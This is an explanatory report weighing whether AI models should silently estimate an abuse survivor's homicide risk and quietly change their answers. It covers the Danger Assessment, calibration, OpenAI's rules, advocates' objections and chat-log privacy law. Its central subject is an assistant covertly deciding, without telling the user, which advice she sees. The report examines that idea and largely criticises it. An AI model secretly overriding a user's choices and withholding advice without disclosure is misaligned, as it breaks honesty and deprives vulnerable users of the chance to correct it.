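# Should Conversational AI Silently Assess How Much Danger an Abused Person Is In?

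## What silent danger assessment is, and the terms needed to judge it

People whose partners hurt them sometimes tell an AI assistant about it while asking for help with something else. In an invented example, a user asks how to get off a lease she shares with her partner. Halfway through the message, she writes that he "grabbed my throat last week" and that she plans to leave on Friday. Her question is about tenancy law, but the message is also a disclosure, meaning a message in which someone describes abuse, whether or not they call it abuse or ask about it.

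A trained reader would notice the mentions of the throat and Friday, because strangulation and separation are both danger signs, facts that research links to a higher risk of homicide. The nurse researcher Jacquelyn Campbell compared women whose partners had killed or nearly killed them with other abused women in the same US cities. Campbell's *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment* reports that about half of the women who were killed or nearly killed had a partner who had tried to choke them, compared with a tenth of the other abused women. In longer interviews with thirty of the survivors, nearly three quarters described a large change in the relationship before the attack, usually that the woman was leaving.

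### Four ways to answer her

The assistant could give the same safety information to everyone who discloses abuse. A user who asked about her lease would get an answer to that question, plus the same hotline number and brief advice on leaving safely as a user whose partner had only ever shouted at her.

The AI could instead name a danger sign without judging how much danger she is in overall. It would tell her that a partner who has put his hands on her throat is more likely to kill her later, and perhaps that the time around leaving is dangerous.

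The assistant could instead ask openly. Advocates, the trained workers who support survivors at domestic violence services, have sets of questions for thinking about danger, and the assistant could offer to go through some with her. She could say no and go back to the lease.

The remaining option is to estimate her risk silently. The assistant notices "throat" and "Friday", judges how likely this man is to kill or gravely hurt her, and adjusts its answer accordingly. If it judges the risk to be high, it might put the hotline above the lease steps, press her to speak to an advocate before Friday, or leave out the usual advice to write to the landlord, because a reply could reach her partner. If it judges the risk to be low, it gives her the lease steps with a phone number at the bottom. She sees only the answer she is given and can't know that a different estimate would have changed it.

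This report uses the term "implicit danger triage" for that last option, in which an assistant estimates a user's danger from what they write, without being asked or telling them, and varies its answer based on the estimate. ("Triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency.) The definition includes secrecy because a user who knows about the estimate can correct it, for example by adding that her abuser owns a gun or moved abroad yesterday. It also requires that the answer vary, because otherwise the estimate would make no difference to the user.

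The line between silently assessing danger and simply naming a danger sign is not always clear. An assistant that brings up strangulation whenever a user mentions a throat is responding to one fact, and she can see which fact. If its warning becomes more urgent when the same message also mentions Friday, it is weighing signs together, which it can do without the software calculating a number. A workable test is whether the answer depends on an overall judgement of her danger that she cannot see. The user may also not be the survivor. She may be a friend writing on the survivor's behalf, or the abuser may be writing from the survivor's phone.

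None of the four options guarantees a good answer. *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, a news page from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, describes a study that found this problem in chatbots' advice to people facing technology-enabled abuse, such as spyware on a phone. An assistant could estimate danger perfectly and still give poor advice.

### Recognising abuse, predicting assault, predicting homicide

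Discussions of AI and domestic violence tend to run together three tasks that call for different evidence.

Recognising abuse means working out whether it is happening now or happened recently. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises American clinicians, recommends screening women of reproductive age for it with a brief questionnaire. USPSTF's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) names several, including HITS ("Hurt, Insult, Threaten, Scream"). Clinicians need such questionnaires because many people don't mention abuse until someone asks them directly, and some don't mention it even then. A positive result indicates current or recent abuse but doesn't predict what will happen next. In the lease message, the user has already provided most of the information the assistant needs to recognise abuse.

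Predicting repeat assault means estimating whether someone who has been violent will be violent again. Police and courts want this estimate when they decide on bail or supervision, and they have their own tools for it, such as the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), which officers can score from police records.

The risk factors for assault and homicide overlap but are not the same, so the evidence suggests that predicting homicide takes more than raising the threshold used to predict assault. In Campbell's study, 30% of the 311 killings followed no known physical abuse. *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide* (Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues, 2022), a review of 33 studies, cites research that ties these killings more to certain factors, such as separation and threats to kill, than to a steady progression of violence.

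Homicide is also too rare to study easily, so most validation studies instead measure near-lethal violence, meaning an attack that could have killed. Campbell's criteria for this included a gunshot or stab wound to the head, neck or torso, and strangulation to the point of losing consciousness. A claim that an instrument "predicts homicide" may therefore be based on near-lethal attacks rather than deaths.

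These differences limit what a test of an AI system can show. An assistant might recognize the abuse in every message like the one about the lease and still do no better than chance at identifying which senders face an attempt on their lives.

### Where the Danger Assessment came from

A risk instrument is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers have tested against past or later violence. The best known one for partner homicide is the Danger Assessment. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues count eight instruments designed and tested specifically to predict such killings. Six are the Danger Assessment or adaptations of it, and the other two come from Spain. A book chapter, *The Danger Assessment*, calls it the only such instrument, which is probably too strong now.

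The Danger Assessment began more as a nursing procedure than as a prediction tool. Campbell was a nurse and doctoral student in Michigan when she built it in the mid-1980s, drawing on four studies that had looked back at killings and serious injuries in abusive relationships. She then asked abused women, shelter workers and police to comment on it. *Nursing assessment for risk of homicide with battered women* (Campbell, 1986) describes the procedure. The woman marks each violent incident of the past year on a calendar and rates how bad it was, then answers 15 yes-or-no questions, alone or with a nurse. That takes about ten minutes and is followed by a conversation of about five minutes, which Campbell considered essential.

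The nurse adds up the score and shows it to the woman, but "makes no actual predictions". She judges her own danger and decides what to do about it. A later printing of the form, reproduced in *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* by Campbell, Webster and colleagues, opens with the same disclaimer, "We cannot predict what will happen in your case".

Women could also refuse. In the first study, 79 completed the form and 13 declined, about half of them for lack of time and the rest because they were sure nobody would be killed. Those who declined had, on average, suffered less severe abuse. But one woman in a relationship with escalating violence on both sides saw no need for the form because she could already predict that she or her partner would be dead within a year.

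The 1986 questions covered guns, threats to kill, forced sex, jealousy and beatings during pregnancy, among other things, but not choking or separation, the two danger signs in the lease message. The form with a 1988 copyright includes a question about choking, and the 20-question version later added separation. The list of danger signs comes from research and has changed, so an assistant that relied on an old list would miss the most alarming sentence in the message.

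The form has also moved closer to prediction over the years. The current edition, described in Alliance for Hope's *Danger Assessment* (2019), weights its 20 questions, and professionals can train in scoring and interpreting them. Campbell sorts the weighted totals into bands, from "variable danger" below 8 points to "extreme danger" at 18 or more. She calls the lowest band "variable" rather than "low" because she wants women in it to hear that their danger can change quickly. She also warns professionals never to deny anyone services because of a score.

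Campbell wrote in 1986 that nobody will ever know exactly how well the instrument predicts, because going through it with a woman may itself prevent a killing. Later versions have the same problem, and so would an assistant that changed its answers according to its estimates of danger. If the changed answers protected people, those it had rated most at risk would come to less harm than they otherwise would have, and the estimates would look less accurate than they were.

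### Reading an accuracy figure

Suppose 100 survivors complete a risk instrument and researchers find out what happens to them over the following year. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Suffered near-lethal violence | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share the instrument flagged among people who later suffered the outcome. Here it flagged 8 of 10, or 80%, and the two it missed are false negatives. Specificity is the share it did not flag among people who did not suffer the outcome. Here that was 72 of 90, also 80%, and the 18 it did flag are false positives.

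A flagged woman would most want to know how likely the attack is in her case, which neither figure measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who suffer the outcome, which here is 8 of 26, or 31%. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the group over the period in question. The table's base rate of 10% is far above any realistic rate of homicide.

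All of these figures except the base rate also depend on the cut-off, the score at or above which a case counts as high risk. Raising the cut-off produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Campbell and colleagues write that professionals may miss women in extreme danger if the cut-off is too high, and may frighten women needlessly and restrict a man's liberty unfairly if it is too low.

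To compare instruments without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table allows a rough calculation. Pairing each of the 10 women who were later attacked with each of the 90 who were not gives 900 pairs. The instrument flagged only the woman who was later attacked in 576 pairs, only the other woman in 36, and both or neither in 288. Counting each tie as half, by convention, gives 720 out of 900, an AUC of 0.80.

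Standards in this field are modest. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.6 to 0.7 as acceptable, and at 0.65 an instrument puts about one pair in three in the wrong order. (The Danger Assessment's own AUC has ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the version and the study.)

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks cases by risk. Calibration is how closely the tool's predicted probabilities match how often the outcome happens.

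Suppose the instrument in the table estimates a 31% chance of a near-lethal attack for each woman it flags and a 3% chance for each of the others. Those estimates match what happened. If it estimated 90% and 30% instead, it would still flag the same 26 women, so its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would not change. But its estimates would imply about 46 attacks among the 100 women, when there were 10.

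*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart disease risk that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. Doctors who treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have selected 110 men in every thousand with one model and 206 with the other. The model that selected 206 had the higher AUC, but it overestimated risk.

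The disagreement can be much wider for a single person. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five models to detect blood clots in the leg, using the same six facts about the same 6,087 patients. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, yet their estimates of one patient's probability of a clot ranged from 3% to 37%. Poor calibration explained part of the spread, but even the well-calibrated models sometimes gave estimates on different sides of the treatment threshold for the same patient.

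Partner violence instruments have this problem too. *Predictive Properties of the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA)* followed 300 men in northern Saskatchewan who had been in court for partner violence. The expected rates from Ontario were too high for men with high scores and too low for men in the lower middle of the range. Van Calster and colleagues say a common cause of such errors is taking a model from a place where the outcome is common to one where it is rarer. An assistant would face an extreme form of this problem, because much of what researchers know about danger signs comes from women whom police, hospitals or shelters had already seen, and people who mention a partner while asking about a lease are surely a more mixed group.

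Calibration matters more than ranking in implicit danger triage. A shelter with one free bed and five callers can manage with a good ranking, but an assistant has only one user and nobody to rank her against. If it changes its answer when its estimate of her danger passes some level, an inaccurate estimate can change the answer for the wrong users.

People disagree about what the assistant should do with the lease message. Some think an assistant that can recognise signs of lethal danger should act on them without being asked, as an attentive friend or nurse would. Others think no AI system should estimate a survivor's danger, silently or openly, and that everyone who discloses abuse should get the same good safety information. A third view is that the assistant should say plainly what it has noticed, offer the danger questions, and leave the judgement to her.

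## The case for estimating danger from the conversation

The first argument for estimating danger from the conversation is that survivors already talk to chatbots. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, a US service that answers calls, chats and texts around the clock, tested an AI chatbot called Ruth on its website for five weeks. Visitors started nearly 8,000 chats, or about 230 a day, more than nine times the Hotline's estimate. They sent over 80,000 messages, about ten per chat, and 78% of users indicated that Ruth's responses were helpful.

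The National Domestic Violence Hotline says Ruth is for people who can't safely use its live services or aren't ready to discuss their relationship with a person. Its home page also offers Ruth when visitors are "unable to reach a live advocate". One user in the pilot had been "too afraid to talk to someone about my feelings". Ruth often encouraged users to contact an advocate when they could do so safely, and the Hotline says Ruth won't replace its advocates.

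The pilot is good evidence of demand, but it can't show that the advice was safe. A woman who doesn't know that strangulation is a danger sign wouldn't notice that a reply had left it out, and might well rate that reply as helpful. Ruth's users had also gone to a domestic violence website, unlike someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about a lease. It is much less clear how many survivors confide in general-purpose assistants. In *AI's Next Safety Test*, D'Rosario (2025) called on developers to publish how often users ask about domestic violence and how their systems respond.

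Ashley Rumschlag, whose organisation runs Hope, a chatbot for survivors, told Nonprofit Quarterly that many people never go to a domestic violence provider because they don't want to talk to someone. The article puts the share of abuse cases that anyone reports at 2.5% to 15%, but that figure may be unreliable, because the article also attributes to the World Health Organization an estimate that all women worldwide have experienced domestic violence. If Rumschlag is right, the woman in the lease example may tell only the assistant about her throat before she leaves on Friday.

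### She may not know which detail matters

The woman asked about the lease and mentioned her throat in passing. She can't ask about a danger sign if she doesn't recognize it as one. Some survivors underestimate their danger, and Rumschlag says many don't think of what is happening to them as abuse if the abuser hasn't hit them yet.

Defenders of triage say that a reply confined to tenancy law is not neutral, because the developer chose it, either by training the assistant to stick to the question or by not training it to do anything else. Most people would think badly of a tenancy lawyer who read the same message, drafted the notice to the landlord and never mentioned the rest of it.

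This is persuasive, but it only supports telling her that strangulation is a danger sign, which the assistant could do without estimating anything. To justify an estimate, defenders must also show that danger signs combine. A message might mention strangulation, a gun, a custody dispute and a departure date, and a frightened person reading on a phone won't take in four equally urgent warnings. The reply has to put one first, and defenders would say the assistant should choose it by weighting the signs, as the current Danger Assessment does.

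### Every answer already implies a judgement of danger

The best argument for this position is that an assistant can't avoid judging danger, because any reply fitted to its context already reflects a judgement. When an abused woman asks about her lease, an assistant that puts the hotline number below the lease steps is treating the lease as more urgent. If it suggests emailing the landlord, it is assuming that a reply in her inbox won't put her at risk.

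A little decision theory makes this more precise. Suppose the assistant must either open with a serious warning or leave it out. Let *p* be the probability that she is in grave danger, *L* the harm of leaving out the warning when she is, and *C* the harm of giving it when she isn't, such as frightening her or losing her trust. The warning is worth giving when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

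If leaving out a needed warning is 99 times as bad as giving a needless one, an assistant should give the warning whenever the chance that it is needed is above 1%. An assistant that leaves it out is then acting as though that chance were below 1%, even if nobody has calculated it.

On this view, developers are choosing between a tested estimate and an untested one. A language model will respond to "throat" and "Friday" in some way regardless. Without tests, its developer can't know whether its replies become more urgent because the user described strangulation or typed in capitals.

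I think some judgement is unavoidable, but the argument doesn't show that it has to be about the particular person disclosing abuse. A developer could write one good safety message, have advocates check it, and attach it to every reply to a disclosure. This still involves a judgement about danger, but it covers everyone who discloses abuse, so no individual gets a rating that could be wrong.

The formula also implies that an estimate is useful only when the best answer for a woman in great danger isn't the best answer for someone else. Including a hotline number has almost no downside, so *C* and the threshold are both close to zero, and everyone who discloses abuse should get the number. An estimate is useful in deciding whether to advise writing to the landlord, because leaving that advice out may protect a woman whose partner reads her email, but another woman may need written notice to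 stop owing rent. It is also useful in deciding whether to urge someone to speak to an advocate before Friday, since doing so could delay a departure that was already well planned.

### Asking could drive her away

Defenders of a silent estimate worry that an abused woman would leave the chat if the assistant asked her for more information. The Danger Assessment's questions are a lot to ask someone who came for help with a lease. Some women in Campbell's first study declined to complete the assessment, and it is easier to close a chat than to refuse a nurse.

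People who build chatbots for survivors describe users who would be easily discouraged. Anne Wintemute, a co-founder of the company behind Aimee, told Nonprofit Quarterly that survivors can feel guilty about relying on another person, and that they can tell an AI anything without it offering to call their mother. A silent estimate uses only what survivors have already written, so they don't have to answer more questions.

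Estimating the danger silently might also help if her partner reads the conversation. D'Rosario points out that a question about leaving safely can stay in a chat history that anyone sharing the device can open. It would be worse for him to find twenty answered questions about whether he might kill her than advice on a lease. A silent estimate hides the rating from him, but he could still learn that she has told someone from her own message or from a reply that opens with a domestic violence hotline.

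It is unclear how many users would leave if an assistant asked about danger. Ruth's users sent about ten messages per chat on average, so the subject itself doesn't seem to drive people away, although these users had come to talk about abuse. An assistant could also answer the lease question first and then offer the danger questions, and the user would lose very little by saying no.

### OpenAI's rules on danger to life

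Supporters of triage can also point out that a major developer already has its assistants infer danger without being asked. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a rule on self-harm that neither users nor outside developers can override (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, the assistant should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user has said nothing explicit about suicide.

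OpenAI's example is a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern for the user's safety and suggests a crisis line. A reply that offers sympathy and then lists hardware stores breaks the rule. Like the lease message, the rope message puts a practical question next to a sign of danger, and a defender can fairly ask why an assistant should consider more than the question in one case and not the other.

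Under another rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent physical harm without being judgemental or prescriptive. The examples include a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a stranger lingering outside the user's home at night. In the example of the stranger, OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest calling the emergency services, and considers it overstepping for the assistant to say it is contacting the police itself. Neither this rule nor the one on self-harm includes an example about a violent partner.

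The rope example is only a partial precedent, though. The assistant infers danger without being asked, but it tells the user that it is worried, so the user can reply that the rope is for a boat. In implicit danger triage, the assistant would not share its worry, so the user would not have that chance to correct it.

OpenAI has come closer to silent assessment elsewhere. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a system that sends conversations showing acute distress to a model better suited to them. ChatGPT doesn't announce the switch, but it will tell users which model is active if they ask. The company went further in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT is to be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. ChatGPT would then be assessing risk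 without being asked and changing its answer accordingly, which is most of what triage involves.

But its purpose is to protect other people from the user. The review process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has the same purpose. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a small number get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. This process might catch an abuser who described a plan to kill his partner, but it isn't designed to find a woman who describes what he has done to her. The company's account doesn't mention partner violence.

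The review process is also a weaker precedent than it looks because people check what the software flags. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. In implicit danger triage, the assistant would act on its estimate within seconds, without anyone checking it.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, and parts of the new version could support either side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that it has new sections on using context, such as past chats, and on supporting people's own choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the context guidance as telling the model to use what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" where possible. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage against a model that "privately decides"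 what someone really wants, because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. OpenAI prefers that the model raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

That passage is about wants rather than danger, but an assistant that quietly drops the advice about the landlord because it has rated her at high risk has still made a decision for her. Under a related principle in the 2025 version of the rules, if instructions from OpenAI or an outside developer materially change an answer, the assistant must not apply them quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless they are explicitly confidential. Written rules are only a guide to what assistants do, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

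### Few people defend the silent version

Almost nobody argues in print that an assistant should silently estimate a survivor's chance of being killed. The researchers who come closest want people to supervise the detection of abuse and an open assessment to follow.

D'Rosario makes one of the strongest public calls for detection, arguing that the systems developers use to recognise suicidal users could also recognise conversations that signal coercion or fear. But he mainly wants detection so that the assistant can hide those conversations from anyone else who uses the device. He also wants a quick-exit button and accurate referrals to services. None of this requires estimating how likely the user is to die. The chatbot makers don't ask for such an estimate either. Rhiana Spring, who founded the organisation behind the chatbot Sophia, says Sophia is meant to bring survivors to a support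 service and help them gather evidence.

D'Rosario's comparison with suicide does show that developers can train for this kind of recognition and measure the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut the share of responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement in how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify which distressed users will later harm themselves. A danger estimate for survivors would need evidence of that kind of prediction.

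### What defenders would have to show

Justifying silent assessment would first require evidence that an assistant can estimate danger from the few facts people type, and that its probabilities are well calibrated for its users. Users, including those it wrongly rates as low risk, would also have to be better off with the answers it changes than with one good safety message for everyone.

Keeping the estimate secret needs a separate justification, because the assistant could share even a very accurate one with the abused person. Defenders of secrecy have to show that telling people the estimate, or asking them about the danger, would drive away or endanger enough of them to outweigh the benefit of letting them correct mistakes.

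## The case against any AI estimate of a survivor's danger

Some organisations that support advocates reject AI risk assessment altogether, whether or not the survivor knows about it. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) represents 56 coalitions against domestic violence across US states and territories. Its 2025 guide for advocates, *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, calls it "both dangerous and unethical" to use AI to evaluate a survivor's risk level, or to decide who is eligible for services or whose case is urgent. NNEDV argues that prediction models in social services and policing have a history of bias and error, and that every survivor's situation is unique. It believes these decisions need human judgement, cultural competence and empathy, which an algorithm doesn't have.

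Tech Safety Canada, a project of the shelter network Women's Shelters Canada, agrees. Its training slides, *Using AI Safely in Survivor Advocacy* (Wong, 2026), list "risk assessment or prioritization" among the tasks where AI should never replace humans, along with counselling and crisis response. Wong does accept AI for checking grammar or for writing grant applications that contain no survivor's information, and warns that banning it at work fails because staff will use it quietly.

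NNEDV's guide cites no study of AI danger ratings for survivors, so its verdict is a professional judgement. Researchers can measure the bias and error the guide objects to, and developers might reduce them, but no level of accuracy could address its objection that software lacks empathy.

In *When AI Thinks for Humans, Children Die*, Mandel of the Safe & Together Institute worries about error but doesn't want a ban. Mandel describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, and the draft presented the doll as a "notable strength" of the parents. The state responded by banning ChatGPT from child protection work. One draft doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes. Mandel wants to build better tools with survivors and frontline workers, but also thinks it is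 dangerous for AI to tell professionals what to do.

### From a shelter to a question about a lease

NNEDV and Wong are advising people who work at services. The woman asking about her lease chose the assistant herself, and both organisations respect that choice. Wong writes in the slides that "Survivors may choose AI" but "Staff must not introduce risk". NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (2025) leaves survivors to decide whether and how to use AI. Neither the guide for advocates nor Wong's slides explain what a general assistant should do with a message like the one about the lease. If developers applied the same rule to assistants, everyone who disclosed abuse would presumably get the same safety information.

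Part of the case for the rule depends on the setting. In a shelter, a rating can decide who gets the last bed, but an assistant doesn't allocate beds. The shelter also has an advocate who could assess the danger instead. The woman with the lease may have told only the assistant, in which case its estimate wouldn't replace anyone's judgement.

Other reasons apply to an assistant at least as strongly. NNEDV fears that a chatbot could falsely reassure a survivor and delay her from seeking help from people. A silent estimate could do this even if the assistant never mentions risk. If she mentions what he did to her throat and gets advice about her lease with a phone number at the bottom, she may conclude that it wasn't so serious. No advocate will read the conversation afterwards and notice the problem.

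A correct estimate also does less good in a chatbot than in a shelter. NNEDV points out that chatbots can't easily bring in a person or call the emergency services. In a shelter, a high rating might lead to a phone call that evening or a room, but an assistant can only give the survivor a different answer.

Every survivor is unique, but that doesn't rule out estimating danger, because the same argument would count against the Danger Assessment, which has the same 20 questions for everyone. Advocates can use a standard form sensibly because they discuss it with the woman, who can tell them what it missed, so there is good reason to distrust an estimate she can't respond to.

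NNEDV's *Best Practices for Technology Companies Responding to Traumatic Disclosures* introduces guidance for companies, written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, on responding with empathy, respect and effective options. Those aims apply directly to the developer of an assistant, but they are too general to settle whether the assistant may estimate danger.

### An assessment she never agreed to

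NNEDV tells advocates never to use AI "behind the scenes" on a survivor's data. The survivor has to know about the tool, understand where her information goes and be able to refuse without losing any help. If she agrees and later feels uneasy, the advocate should stop using the tool and delete whatever they can.

The woman with the lease knows she is writing to an AI, but she asked it for help with a tenancy, and she can't refuse an assessment she doesn't know about. This matters more for her than for most users because her partner may already decide what she reads and whom she talks to. An NNEDV primer on legal privilege describes restoring survivors' power and control over their lives, including over their information, as a core mission of advocacy. An assistant that secretly decides which advice to show her has better motives than her partner, but it is also making choices for her.

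Defenders can reply that people often form silent impressions. A hotline worker who hears the word "throat" starts to worry without asking the caller's permission. Even giving everyone the same safety message depends on a silent inference, because the assistant has to recognise abuse before it can attach the message. If every inference needed consent, an assistant could never respond to abuse that someone disclosed while asking about something else.

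That reply answers a broad version of the consent objection but not a narrower one, which is that the assessment can change the answer she gets without her knowing. When an assistant adds safety information to the lease steps, she can see that it inferred abuse and can correct it if it's wrong. If it silently drops the advice to write to the landlord, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

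Disclosing the assessment in the terms of service wouldn't do much to fix this. Few people who urgently need to get out of a lease will have read the terms. NNEDV notes that people often "agree" to an app's use of their data just by using it, and doesn't regard that as meaningful consent.

Secrecy could also harm users whom the assistant never rates. NNEDV's *Tech Talk 12* mentions the "chilling effect" that fear of surveillance can have on people seeking help. Our Wave's *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors?* says chatbots appeal to survivors of sexual harm partly because they answer privately, without asking who you are. If survivors learned that assistants were secretly rating their danger, some might stop mentioning the abuse, though no one knows how many.

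### What an advocate has to keep confidential

NNEDV's primer separates three ideas that people often confuse. Privacy is the survivor's choice about what to share. Confidentiality is someone else's responsibility to protect what she has shared. Privilege is a legal rule that stops a court from forcing that person to reveal it.

In the US, much of the duty of confidentiality is a condition of federal funding. Victim Rights Law Center's *VAWA, VOCA, and FVPSA Confidentiality Laws* (2022) compares the three main sources: the Violence Against Women Act (VAWA), a law that funds help for crime victims in general (VOCA), and one that funds shelters and other services for family violence (FVPSA). Their rules are similar but not identical.

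The Violence Against Women Act (VAWA) sets strict confidentiality rules. According to the Office on Violence Against Women's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the VAWA Confidentiality Provision* (2017), a service funded under the act can't release information that identifies a survivor, even in encrypted form, unless she has signed an informed, time-limited consent. Saying yes on a hotline call isn't enough, and the service can't make her sign as a condition of getting help. Consent isn't needed when a statute or court requires the disclosure, including under any court-created duty to warn of imminent danger. Even then, the service must try to notify her and take steps to protect her.

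These duties apply to everything a funded service does, even if the grant pays for only a small part of it. They don't apply to partner organisations without VAWA funding, or to the staff who assist victims at police departments. They also don't cover what a survivor says about her abuse at a service's public talk if she isn't seeking its help. The woman with the lease is even further from the law's protection, because she told a technology company rather than a victim service, and did so while asking about something else.

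A chatbot that a funded service ran itself would be a different case. In *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*, Torek (2025), an attorney and technology safety specialist at NNEDV, accepts that developers could tailor some AI tools to comply with these laws but says most widely available chatbots operate outside them.

Privilege comes mainly from state law. *State Confidentiality Statutes* (Waters, Cantrell and colleagues, 2014) collects the states' rules, and most states recognise a privilege for advocates, according to NNEDV's primer. Privilege typically protects confidential communication within a legally recognised relationship, such as that between a survivor and her advocate.

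A chatbot is unlikely to qualify. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection, which covers legal preparation, applied to a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The defendant had used Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, and FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents on devices they seized. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) lists AI tools' lack of law licences among the judge's reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind. The ruling concerned privilege for lawyers rather than for advocates, but a chatbot isn't a domestic violence counsellor either.

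A survivor could even weaken a legal privilege she already has. NNEDV's primer gives the example of Martha Stewart, who forwarded an email exchange with her lawyer to her daughter. A court ruled that Stewart had given up attorney-client privilege for that email. If a survivor pasted her advocate's advice into a chatbot, her partner's lawyer could argue that she had given up the privilege for that advice.

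These rules restrict what an advocate can disclose, but they don't stop the advocate from estimating danger. The District of Columbia's law, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a domestic violence counsellor tell the police what they need to know to protect someone from a substantial risk of imminent and serious injury. To use that exception, the counsellor must first judge how much danger the person is in. The assistant's lack of a confidentiality duty is therefore a reason to worry about where a survivor's chat might end up, whether or not the assistant estimates anything.

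### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company for using articles to train AI, and the plaintiffs wanted the logs as possible evidence. Torek explained that the order covered chats that users had deleted and those in "Temporary Chat" mode, which many believed were private. NNEDV's president, Stephanie Love-Patterson, warned of "exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court" in the organisation's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025).

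That order is no longer in force. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving output from accounts linked to listed website domains. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small legal and security team can open the saved logs, and that the company has resumed removing deleted chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. Wong's slides, dated February 2026, still presented the order as current.

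In January 2026, a judge in the lawsuit upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million chat logs and rejected its privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court had cut the number of logs from tens of billions, that the logs would not identify users, and that a protective order limits how the parties can use them. Removing names may not be enough to protect the identity of someone who has described her life in detail. The Office on Violence Against Women warns that in a rural area, even a person's race or number of children can identify her.

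This shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete a survivor's chats, though it doesn't give her abusive partner access to them. The greater risk to her is probably a custody or protection case in which his lawyer asks for her own records. Torek notes that parties often use digital evidence to attack someone's credibility, intent or fitness.

### A danger level in the log

Suppose the assistant had saved a note reading "high risk of homicide" beside the lease message. In a custody case, her partner's lawyer could argue that she had knowingly kept the children in a dangerous home. If the note had read "low risk", the lawyer could use it to suggest that she was exaggerating when she asked for a protection order.

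An assistant with a memory could also carry the rating into later chats. Months later, the rating might still affect the answers a survivor gets, even if she has moved away or her abuser has found her new address. Campbell warned that danger can change quickly, and a saved rating would not change with it.

The simplest reply is that an assistant can make an estimate without storing it. This leaves no note, but the answer shaped by the estimate stays in the chat. Mistakes also become harder to find, because the developer can't check the estimates against what users wrote. Nor can it explain to a user why she got a particular answer. The developer would therefore have to test the system on people who had agreed to take part.

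Another reply, which is mostly right, is that her own words reveal as much as any score. EFF, the digital rights group, argued during the dispute over the preservation order that ordinary chats together form a comprehensive portrait of someone's life. A judge would learn more from "Grabbed my throat last week" than from a rating of "high." But a low rating adds a claim she never made, and a court might mistake it for an expert opinion.

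Refusing to estimate also doesn't make the chat private. OpenAI had to preserve deleted conversations whether or not anyone had assessed the danger in them. Wong wants advocates to tell survivors that AI is not confidential support and to discourage them from sharing personal details with it. That is good advice for users of any assistant. NNEDV (2019) advises services that run their own chat lines to collect as little information as possible and not to store conversations. By that standard, a silent estimate is better than an open questionnaire in one respect, because it adds no new answers to the log.

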